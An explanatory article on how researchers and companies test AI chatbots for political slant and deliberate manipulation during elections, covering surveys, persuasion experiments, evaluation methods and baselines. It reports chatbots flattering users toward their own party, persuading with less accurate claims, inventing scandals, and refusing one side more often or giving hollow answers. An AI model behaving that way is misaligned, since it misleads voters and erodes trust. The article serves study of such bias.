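# Independent, repeated testing of AI chatbots for political slant and manipulation around elections

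## Why outsiders test chatbots around elections

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. The best known include ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). Voters have begun to ask them questions they once took to a newspaper, a voter guide or a well-informed relative, such as who is on the ballot, where a candidate stands on immigration, whether a rumour is true and, sometimes, whom to vote for. Civil society groups, universities and newsrooms have responded by asking the chatbots sets of political questions during campaigns and examining the answers. Many of these tests look for false statements. Others try to establish whether the answers lean toward a party or candidate, and whether someone deliberately made them lean, which is much harder.

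Outsiders test chatbots partly because the answers are private. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson said he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement, and the chatbot compared the Senate candidates for him issue by issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Los Angeles voter who hoped to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor asked Claude for help, and Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. A rival campaign can read a newspaper's endorsement and reply to it, but no campaign saw these conversations. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, add that answers differ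 between users and from week to week, and that a researcher who did not ask at the time cannot reconstruct them afterwards.

Outside testing is only a few years old. In 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European nonprofits, repeatedly questioned Microsoft's chatbot before elections in Switzerland and Germany. Early in 2024, the AI Democracy Projects had American election officials and AI specialists grade chatbot answers together. *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* (Burke, 2024) reported their finding that false answers threatened to keep people from voting. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests for political slant in 2025.

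### What the voter is talking to

A chatbot has several parts, and each can slant its answers. The central part is the language model, a network trained on an enormous body of text to continue a passage plausibly, then trained further to give the kind of answer its developers want. If the texts or the people who rate answers during training favour one side's arguments, the model may come to favour them too, even if nobody intended it. Metaxa and Engler cite evidence that training data plays a significant role in a model's political responses, and that later training on diverse viewpoints can lead a model to summarise several positions instead of taking one.

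The company inserts a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see, before each conversation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) states that the system prompts in every Claude.ai conversation include explicit instructions on political neutrality. An instruction to favour somebody would take effect the same way, immediately and for everyone. Software developers who connect to the model through its API may not get the consumer product's prompt at all.

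Chatbots rely on web search for events that happened after their training, so their answers about those events depend on whether they search and which pages they find. Anthropic asked two of its models more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms, and they searched 92 and 95 percent of the time. An answer can be lopsided simply because the chatbot found more detailed material on one candidate than on the other. In Johnson's conversation, ChatGPT described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's immigration record at some length but said less about the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, for this reason.

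Filters are separate programs that screen the user's question or the draft answer and can block either. Google at first restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Blocking questions about all candidates at least treats them equally, but a filter that blocked questions about one party's candidates more often than the other's would skew what voters learn, even if every answer that got through was accurate and fair.

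Finally, memory carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, reports a test run through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users just before the midterms. Switching memory on moved answers toward the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The shift is small, but it runs in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so a tester who averaged over all users could see no slant. Researchers use the terms accommodation and sycophancy for this shift toward what the user seems to believe or want. Johnson had noticed it independently and told NPR that ChatGPT was "kind of a people pleaser."

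### Error, slant and manipulation

Reports about chatbots and elections often fail to distinguish between three faults. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot where two hypothetical Senate candidates, Alder and Brandt, stand on prescription drug prices.

The chatbot replies that Brandt voted against a price cap in 2023. This is a factual error, because the voting record shows that Brandt voted for it.

Now suppose every sentence in the reply is true, but Alder's plan gets four sentences and an estimate of the savings, while Brandt's gets one sentence and two objections from critics. A single reply like this may be chance. If it happens across dozens of races, and Alder's party is treated more favorably each time, the answers have a slant, meaning a systematic tilt toward or against a side, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline here is equal treatment.

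In the last version, the voter gets the same lopsided reply, but the cause is a consultant working for Alder, who put up forty websites about the flaws in Brandt's plan for chatbots to find. This is political manipulation, meaning slant that someone caused on purpose. A government could also cause it, as could an employee who added a line to the system prompt.

Slant and manipulation can produce identical answers, so telling them apart requires evidence about the cause. Errors can also create slant. A chatbot whose mistakes fall mostly on one party's candidates is slanted, while one whose mistakes fall evenly is only inaccurate, so a high error rate alone doesn't show political lean. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, reports a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, in which 29 percent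 of answers to ordinary English-language questions fell short. More than half of those were incomplete or unclear, and only 6 percent of all answers were plainly inaccurate. These figures don't show which party, if any, the failures helped.

### How many voters ask

Estimates of how many U.S. adults use AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 8 percent of 5,273 adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center in which 40 percent said they had used AI for election-related information. Both figures could be right, because the surveys measured different things.

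Estimates of how many Americans get government information or news from AI chatbots depend on how often someone must do so to be counted. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, 11 percent said they got information about the government from a chatbot at least daily, another 11 percent at least weekly, 27 percent less often and 51 percent never. The share who use chatbots this way is therefore 11, 22 or 49 percent, depending on whether the cutoff is daily, weekly or ever. Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15 percent get news from chatbots at least sometimes, but the figure is 35 percent if those who answered "rarely" are included.

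Estimates of chatbot use also depend on the topic a survey asks about, since "politics" covers far more than "the 2026 elections", and on whether it asks what people do or what they intend to do. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56 percent of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves a large minority who do. On intended use, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 percent of registered voters in May thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Metaxa and Engler cite a February poll in which 39 percent of voters said much the same about candidates or elections. The difference in wording hardly explains so wide a gap. Differences in how the pollsters recruited respondents may have contributed, but the published figures don't settle it.

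Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 42 percent of all adults, or 86 percent of chatbot users, use chatbots to search for information. NPR mistakenly reported the 42 percent as a share of chatbot users.

Questions about chatbots also miss people who type a candidate's name into a search engine and read the AI summary at the top. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Nobody seems to know how many of those summaries concern elections. Still, the 8 percent figure is best read as the share of people who deliberately consult a chatbot about this year's races, and more people surely see AI answers.

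Tests should take into account what that 8 percent want to know. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) cites Pew's finding that 76 percent of them looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked whether something they had heard was accurate, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote. That last group is only about 3 percent of adults, but in the United States that is still millions of people.

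### Whether the answers change minds

Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model instructed to argue for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*). Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times what earlier studies had measured for television-style campaign advertisements. In experiments with the same design in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

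*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) examined what makes chatbots persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent, while tailoring the message to the individual added little. The models persuaded chiefly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

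Both experiments tested deliberate persuasion. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) came closer to testing unintended influence. In that study, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with three models that had not been instructed to persuade them. The Democratic nominee's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

It is uncertain how far these experimental results apply to everyday chatbot use. Participants in an experiment discuss politics because the researchers asked them to, and the main measurement comes directly afterwards, before they hear opposing arguments from a rival campaign or people they know. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises an analysis of logged conversations by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who classed between 5 and 18 percent of queries as political and found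 requests for facts far more common than requests for judgement. Chatbots in everyday use are also more reticent than those used as advocates in the experiments. In the Princeton test, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Only 7 percent of AP-NORC's respondents placed a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what chatbots tell them about the government. In Caucus AI's poll, undecided voters, who are the most likely to be swayed, were less inclined than committed ones to consult a chatbot (9 percent, against 15 percent of Democratic and 17 percent of Republican voters).

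As a rough estimate, if all of Pew's 8 percent of adults had the one-sided conversation that moved Trump voters 3.9 points, the average across all adults would shift by about 0.3 points, which is more than the margin in some close races. But this assumes that the chatbot argues for one side, which ordinary users rarely encounter. It also leaves out the effect of returning to the same source for months, which a single session cannot measure. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to NPR that the more common effect may be reinforcement, with users leaving more confident in the views they already held without having learned much.

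### Who tests, and what the companies promised

Nonprofits did much of the testing around the 2026 elections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue assessed 2,400 prompts and responses across six models. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest of these studies. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the study had collected 151,872 answers from seven products by late October. In Britain, the think tank Demos asked chatbots about three real Scottish constituencies and, according to the newsletter Anchor Change, found misinformation in 34 percent of the answers, including invented scandals. Universities also ran tests,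 including the Princeton field test, and *The Washington Post* had six chatbots draw up voter guides. Regulators have been less active, though the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 2025 and warned voters not to take voting advice from them.

Most of this work measures accuracy, understandably, because testers can confirm a registration deadline with an election office but have no similar way to confirm that a description of two candidates is fair. As a result, the public knows more about whether chatbots get the date of the election right than about whom they favour.

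The companies' commitments for 2026 were also firmest on practical matters. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local officials, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. The company also barred political advertising and mass campaign messaging, and said it would monitor its models for bias. Anthropic promised a banner directing American voters to TurboVote, another Democracy Works service, and said that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor." Two of its models scored 95 and 96 percent on its own measure of even-handedness.

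Other firms offered less. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found in June that Google's elections statement did not discuss bias and that Meta's did not mention safeguards for its chatbot. xAI had no clear elections policy, and its chatbot would reportedly endorse candidates.

### Why the companies' own tests are not enough

A company knows its chatbot's system prompt, training data and filters, and what users really ask, while outsiders can only guess. Anthropic has also published its method and questions so that anyone can repeat the test. A score of 95 percent should be treated as evidence.

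A company that tests its own chatbot chooses the standard. Anthropic aims at even-handedness and OpenAI at objectivity, and a chatbot could do well on one and poorly on the other, so a voter cannot use the companies' scores to compare their products. Both companies also count it against a model if it refuses to discuss certain political topics, though Bernard doubts that refusing is obviously a form of political bias.

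Company evaluations can also be out of date by the time people vote. Anthropic runs its evaluations before each model launch, but voters use the product months later, with whatever prompt, search results and memory it has by then. The scores Anthropic published in April were for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and by November the Princeton researchers were using Sonnet 5.5. Metaxa and Engler note that companies disclose changes to their system prompts inconsistently, so outsiders cannot assume that an old result still holds.

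The company also has an interest in the outcome. Conservatives in the United States accuse AI developers of building models biased against them, and a developer under that pressure has much more reason to publish reassuring results than embarrassing ones. Metaxa and Engler compare this to social media, where two decades of experience taught researchers not to rely on platforms for data that might be used to criticise them. The problem is worst with manipulation. If a company is suspected of ordering the slant itself, it cannot credibly vouch for its own product, and only a test it does not control can count for much in its favour.

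## What counts as a politically slanted answer

Alder and Brandt were an easy case because two candidates in the same race plainly deserve equal treatment. If a voter asks about a parliament with eight parties and the chatbot spends half its answer on the largest two, a supporter of a small party will call the answer slanted, while a supporter of a large one will call it proportionate. They agree on what the chatbot wrote but not on what a balanced answer would look like. A slant score measures how far answers are from that balanced answer, called the baseline, so the same answers can get a large score, a small one or zero depending on the baseline chosen.

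### Baselines for counting mentions

The simplest tests count how often a chatbot names each party. Suppose a chatbot answering a set of neutral questions names parties A, B and C 60 times each and party D 20 times, for a total of 200 mentions. The table compares each party's share of mentions with three baselines.

| Party | Share of mentions | Gap from equal shares (25 each) | Gap from last election (40/35/15/10) | Gap from current polls (30/30/30/10) |
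|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | +5 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 30% | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 30% | +5 | +15 | 0 |
| D | 10% | −15 | 0 | 0 |

D gets 15 points less than an equal share. Measured against the last election, D gets the right share and C gets double its share, at the expense of A and B. Measured against the polls, there is no slant. All three calculations are correct, so a tester who chose the baseline after seeing the counts could report that the chatbot neglects D, promotes C or is perfectly balanced.

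Giving every party equal space suits a voter who wants to hear all the options, but on a ballot with forty parties it would give a group with a few thousand supporters as much room as the government. The last election result is a matter of record, but using it as the baseline favours parties that were large years ago and allots nothing to a new one. Polls reflect current opinion, but pollsters disagree, and a chatbot that followed them exactly would give the most attention to whoever was already ahead. Comparing the chatbot with press coverage helps to separate what it adds from what it passes on, but if newspapers are themselves lopsided, a chatbot that copies them will look balanced.

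The right baseline also depends on what the voter asked. Polls are the natural baseline for "Who is going to win?", and seat counts for "Which parties are in parliament?" Equal treatment is the easiest baseline to defend for "Who should I vote for?", since the voter has not ruled anybody out. A tester who applies one baseline to all three questions will misjudge some of the answers.

### Several baselines at once

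*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used more than one baseline to study two 2024 elections, the European Parliament election in June and the US presidential election in November. The researchers used automated browsers that typed and scrolled at a human pace and connected through residential internet addresses. The browsers searched from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, and from 15 US counties, eight leaning Democratic and seven Republican. None of the questions named a party or politician. The researchers collected 4,358 first pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, but only 205 answers from the chatbots ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, 128 about the European election and 77 about the American one.

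A language model then picked out the parties and politicians from the headlines and web addresses in the search results and from the full text of the chatbot answers. The researchers checked all the European matches by hand and samples of the American ones. They used a survey of political scientists to help sort the European parties into five families, from radical left to radical right. In a two-party country, almost any answer that mentions one side also mentions the other, so they also counted issues for the United States. They used voter surveys to classify each issue by whether Republicans or Democrats cared about it more. They compared the shares with equal shares, polls, previous election results and press coverage. The press coverage came from about 21,500 European news items and 18,368 American ones.

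The clearest result came from the search engines, which in Europe mentioned the radical right far more than an equal split among party families would give it. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it got more mentions than all the other families combined. On Google, its share of mentions was 30 points higher than its share in the polls, 32 points higher than its share in the previous election and 17 points higher than its share of press coverage. Because the radical right was overrepresented against every baseline, though by different amounts, this finding is much harder to dismiss than one that rests on a single comparison. Google in Germany and Austria was an exception.

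In the United States, Google named the two parties about equally often, with a small but consistent tilt toward Republicans. However, 83 percent of its mentions of issues concerned topics that mattered more to Republican voters, or 62 percent with the economy excluded. The other three engines were closer to balanced and leaned slightly toward Democratic priorities.

ChatGPT was more balanced than Google, though how balanced depends on the baseline. It mentioned the European radical right more than polls or past election results would predict, but no more than the press did, so it may have favoured those parties or just reproduced newspaper coverage. Both chatbots also mentioned the Greens more than most of the baselines would suggest. In the American answers, they rarely named a politician or party, and ChatGPT raised issues roughly in proportion to their importance to voters as a whole.

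The chatbot findings need more caution than the search findings. The 128 European answers cover five countries, two chatbots and four questions, so there are only a handful for each combination. The paper is also inconsistent about how the team gathered them. According to the main text, the team used GPT-4o in the week before the vote, but the supplement lists ChatGPT-3.5. The supplement also dates one set of European answers, taken through the API, to June 2025, a year after the election and therefore too late to show what voters saw.

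Damião and colleagues also counted mentions without measuring their tone, so a chatbot that kept bringing up a radical-right party to warn against it would count as giving that party too much attention. They argue, citing research, that visibility influences votes whatever the tone. That justifies counting mentions, but the counts don't show whether the chatbots treated anyone well or badly.

### Comparing answers to opposite requests

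Tone and quality are easier to compare with paired prompts, which are two requests identical except that the political side is reversed. The tester compares the chatbot's two answers with each other, so they don't need polls or election results as a baseline. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large test of this kind.

The company wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One request might be for a persuasive essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy, and its partner for the same essay in favour of the Republican policy. Other pairs called for stories, jokes or an assessment of the evidence. Each model received each request as a single message, with no follow-up, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

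- Even-handedness is whether both requests got helpful answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low mark.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals are answers in which the model declines the task.

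Anthropic then averaged over all pairs, giving each the same weight regardless of whether voters cared about the topic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness (97 percent), followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), OpenAI's GPT-5 (89) and Meta's Llama 4 (66). The share of answers that acknowledged opposing perspectives was 46 percent for Opus 4.1, 35 for Sonnet 4.5, 34 for Grok 4 and 31 for Llama 4. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. The results aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the other models ran with one, and Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the result.

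In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, up from 95 and 96 percent in April, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, could not find how many prompt pairs the new run used, what graded them or the margin of error. It tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge model from another company rated between 34 and 36 of them even-handed. That is broadly reassuring, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a score of 99 percent from one of 90 percent.

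Even a high score leaves much unknown, including which party the model favors, if either. If a third of Llama 4's pairs were uneven, that is about 450 pairs. Democrats might have received the better answer in half of them and Republicans in the other half, which would make the model erratic but not systematically slanted. Or one party might have received the better answer in all 450. The score would be 66 percent in both cases. An outsider who reran the test could record which party received the better answer, and anyone using the test to look for slant should.

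The figures for opposing perspectives also don't show which side a chatbot favors. A chatbot that added objections to every conservative essay and none to the liberal ones would score 50 percent, higher than Opus 4.1. A higher figure isn't always better, either, since someone preparing for a debate may want the case for one side without interruptions. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing views substantially more often than Opus 4.7. That may be an improvement, but it isn't evidence of less slant unless Opus 4.8 adds caveats equally to both sides' arguments.

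The test also differs from how voters use chatbots. It covers mainly American politics and single messages, and its pairs concern political positions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of American conversations dealt with elections or voting, and only 0.01 percent contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still describe one party's candidates more fully.

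### Comparing answers with an ideal

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes another approach. It measures bias against an ideal objective answer, as defined in the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic appears in five versions: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version refers to racist militarization, and the charged conservative version refers to an invasion.

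OpenAI wrote reference answers that it considered objective and used them to refine the instructions for a grader, its own GPT-5 thinking model. The grader checks each chatbot answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view as illegitimate, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side selectively where several views are legitimate, and refusing a political question without good reason. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and even the reference answers scored above zero.

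The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount, mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplified language. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This may reflect a real asymmetry in the models, but some of the difference may come from the prompts, which aren't exact mirrors of each other. In the border example, the liberal user objects to funding and the conservative user calls for troops.

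A chatbot that warmly agrees with every user, and writes as passionately for the left as for the right, would do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness because it treats both sides the same. It would do badly on OpenAI's test because it amplifies each user's views. The reverse could happen with a chatbot that gives everyone cautious, detached answers but supports the answers it gives one side with slightly better evidence each time. Any single answer might score well on OpenAI's test, but comparing the left and right answers in pairs would show the difference.

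OpenAI also applied its grader to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If ChatGPT's users resembled Claude's, and about 0.5 percent of responses concerned elections, then up to 2 percent of election answers could show signs of bias. The true rate is probably lower, since some of the biased responses must concern other political topics, but voters can learn little about it from the published figure.

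The largest omission is web search, which OpenAI left out because separate systems find and select the sources. That limit is reasonable for a general test of objectivity, but during an election web search supplies most of the chatbot's information about this year's candidates. OpenAI designed the evaluation around US English, though it says early results suggest the same faults appear elsewhere. Its published scores cover GPT-5 and earlier models, and by October 2026 The Stochastic Parrot was already testing GPT-6 Luna.

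### Asking readers of both parties

Someone who distrusts the companies' definitions of slant can let the public judge. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). They collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and had 10,007 Americans compare them in pairs without knowing which model wrote which. The respondents made 180,126 assessments in total.

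Users, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, readers found them less slanted, and Republicans showed modestly more interest in using the models.

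This study carries weight because both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant. Republicans' own position might explain why they saw one, but Democrats had no obvious reason to imagine a tilt in their favour. Perception is still an awkward baseline because it shifts with public opinion. The same answer may seem balanced this year and slanted in four years. Readers also judge only what an answer includes. Someone who has never heard of Brandt's detailed plan for drug prices will not notice that the chatbot left it out.

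Damião and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave the European radical right more than its share of attention. That finding and the result above could both be true of a single chatbot, though they seem to conflict, because the studies measured different things. They also covered different countries and models. A chatbot that often mentioned a radical-right party, usually in critical terms, would overrepresent the party by a count of mentions and strike most readers as left-leaning.

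### Refusing one side more than the other

A chatbot can also slant what voters learn by declining to answer. Suppose a tester makes 100 requests on behalf of each of two parties, and the chatbot refuses 2 for one party and 20 for the other. Its overall refusal rate is 11 percent, the same as that of an unslanted chatbot that refuses 11 requests from each side. A pooled figure, such as those in Anthropic's comparison of models, doesn't show the difference, though a refusal on only one side of a pair should lower the even-handedness score. Testers hide the problem completely if they discard refusals and analyse only the remaining answers, because the chatbot may have treated both parties fairly whenever it replied.

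Models can also refuse questions on some topics more often than on others. Metaxa and Engler, whose AI Watchman project puts the same questions to models every week, saw GPT-5 refuse more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate returned to normal a week later. Refusing to discuss abortion doesn't automatically favour either party, but it does more harm to a party that is campaigning on the subject. It is easier to identify who benefits in other research Metaxa and Engler cite, in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused about a third of prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China.

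In the European part of their study, Damião and colleagues found that refusal rates varied by country. When they questioned ChatGPT by hand, it refused half the prompts in Austria, Germany, Poland and Portugal but 17 percent in Ireland, while Copilot refused half in Ireland and a quarter elsewhere. ChatGPT refused no prompts through the API. The country figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's overall rates of 10 and 20 percent for the two chatbots, and with four questions per country, a rate of one half may mean just two refusals. These results are a reason to measure refusals by country and language, but they are too limited to show that any country's voters were worse off.

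A chatbot can effectively refuse a question while sounding helpful. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers in which one was polite and helpful in tone but said little more than that the issue is complex and people disagree. GPT-5, acting as the grader, sometimes rated these pairs as even-handed. A tester who searches only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will also miss these refusals.

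### Whether neutrality conflicts with accuracy

Some researchers doubt that balance is always desirable, though the discussion so far has assumed it is. For example, fraud did not decide the 2020 presidential election. If a voter asked whether it did, a chatbot that gave the claim and its refutation equal space and respect would leave the voter worse informed.

Metaxa and Engler write that misinformation is more widespread in right-aligned political discourse in the United States, and they cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If they are right, an accurate chatbot will look slanted to anyone who counts how often it contradicts each side. For example, if 30 of 100 popular claims from one party were false and 15 of 100 from the other, a chatbot that never made a mistake would correct the first party twice as often. To contradict both equally, it would have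 to let some false claims pass or dispute some true ones.

The best reply is that facts can't settle most political disagreements, such as how much tax the rich should pay or how to weigh a border's security against the needs of those who want to cross it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose topics that involve such trade-offs between values, and readers of both parties still perceived a lean, which is hard to explain by saying that the facts favour the left. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, but a study of perceptions can't establish whether it also made the answers less accurate. The results of the research on truthfulness may arise because the truth favours one side on the questions the researchers used, or because the material that taught the models what is true was slanted.

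Accuracy alone is also not enough, since a lopsided answer can consist entirely of true sentences, as in the case of Alder and Brandt. Somebody also has to decide which questions have a settled answer, and at present that is mostly the companies, under pressure from governments that have their own views. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that President Trump's executive order on "woke AI" demands that companies doing business with the government keep their chatbots free of political bias, yet defines bias in a way that favours the government's own position on contested issues such as diversity programmes. Hall, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, objects that the administration had offered no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias.

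In practice, both companies distinguish between the two kinds of question. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. This distinction is easy to apply to who won the 2020 election, which is a factual question, and to how high taxes should be, which is a contested one. It is harder to apply to many other questions, such as how immigration affects wages or how a minimum wage affects jobs, where the evidence is mixed and the parties disagree about what it shows.

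An outside tester must also draw this same line, but can publish it before collecting any answers. Questions with a checkable answer then go into an accuracy score, broken down by which party each error helps, and questions of value go into a balance score. Mixed questions are best reported separately, because if a chatbot appears slanted only when they are included, the finding depends on the tester's reading of the evidence and critics can fairly dispute it.

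## Writing the test questions

A chatbot can treat two candidates fairly and still look slanted because of how the tester worded the questions. Suppose a tester asks how much Alder's drug plan would save patients and how much Brandt's would cost taxpayers, and the chatbot answers both with a careful estimate. Anyone who counts the favourable statements will conclude that the chatbot prefers Alder, although the apparent preference came from the questions. Few testers would word their questions so unevenly, but subtler differences in wording can have the same effect, and so can the format of a question.

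Testers have mostly used four kinds of question. The examples here all concern drug prices.

| Kind of question | Example | What the tester gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | "The government should limit what drug companies charge. Agree or disagree?" | A point on a fixed scale |
| Forced choice | "Alder or Brandt? Name one." | A name or a refusal |
| Templated request | "Write an essay about ___", with the blank filled by "limits on drug prices" and then by other topics | A full text on each topic, always requested in the same words |
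| Realistic request | "my insulin went up again, is either of these two going to do anything about it" | The kind of text a voter would read |

A computer can tally the answers to questionnaires and forced-choice questions. Open-ended requests produce several paragraphs that somebody has to interpret, but those paragraphs are much closer to what voters see.

### Political questionnaires

Much of the evidence that language models lean left comes from questionnaires written for people. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, a website where respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". The site converts their answers into positions on an economic and a social scale. The test is quick to run, and every model gets the same questions.

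Some of the test's flaws matter more for a model than for a person. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will therefore score further to the right. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Under their procedure, random answers average out at the centre, so a small model that barely responds to the statements' content can look moderate.

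Debevc and colleagues also gave the test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 14 languages and 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other conditions. On average, most of the models leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. However, the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the score, which also changed when the models reasoned in free text before choosing an option. Running the questionnaire once would not have shown how much the score depended on these choices.

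Questionnaires also reveal little about how a model handles a particular campaign. The Political Compass Test has barely changed since 2001 and doesn't mention any candidates. A model could take a left-wing position on every statement and still describe Alder and Brandt evenly.

### Who the model thinks is asking

A questionnaire on its own contains no information about the person asking, but a model may make assumptions about them. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether such assumptions affect the answers. In April 2026, they questioned six models through an API, without a system prompt: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used a 25-question political quiz from the Pew Research Center, 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys and the Political Compass Test. Pew had recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered the survey questions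 between 2017 and 2021, so the researchers could calculate which group each model's answers resembled more.

They measured resemblance by how far a group's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the model's. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the model strongly agrees. If 60 percent of Democrats strongly agree, 30 percent agree and 10 percent disagree, their answers would have to move half a step on average. The longest possible move is three steps, so the distance is 0.5 divided by 3, or 0.17. If 10 percent of Republicans strongly agree, 20 percent agree, 30 percent disagree and 40 percent strongly disagree, their answers would have to move two steps on average, a distance of 0.67, so the model is closer to the Democrats.

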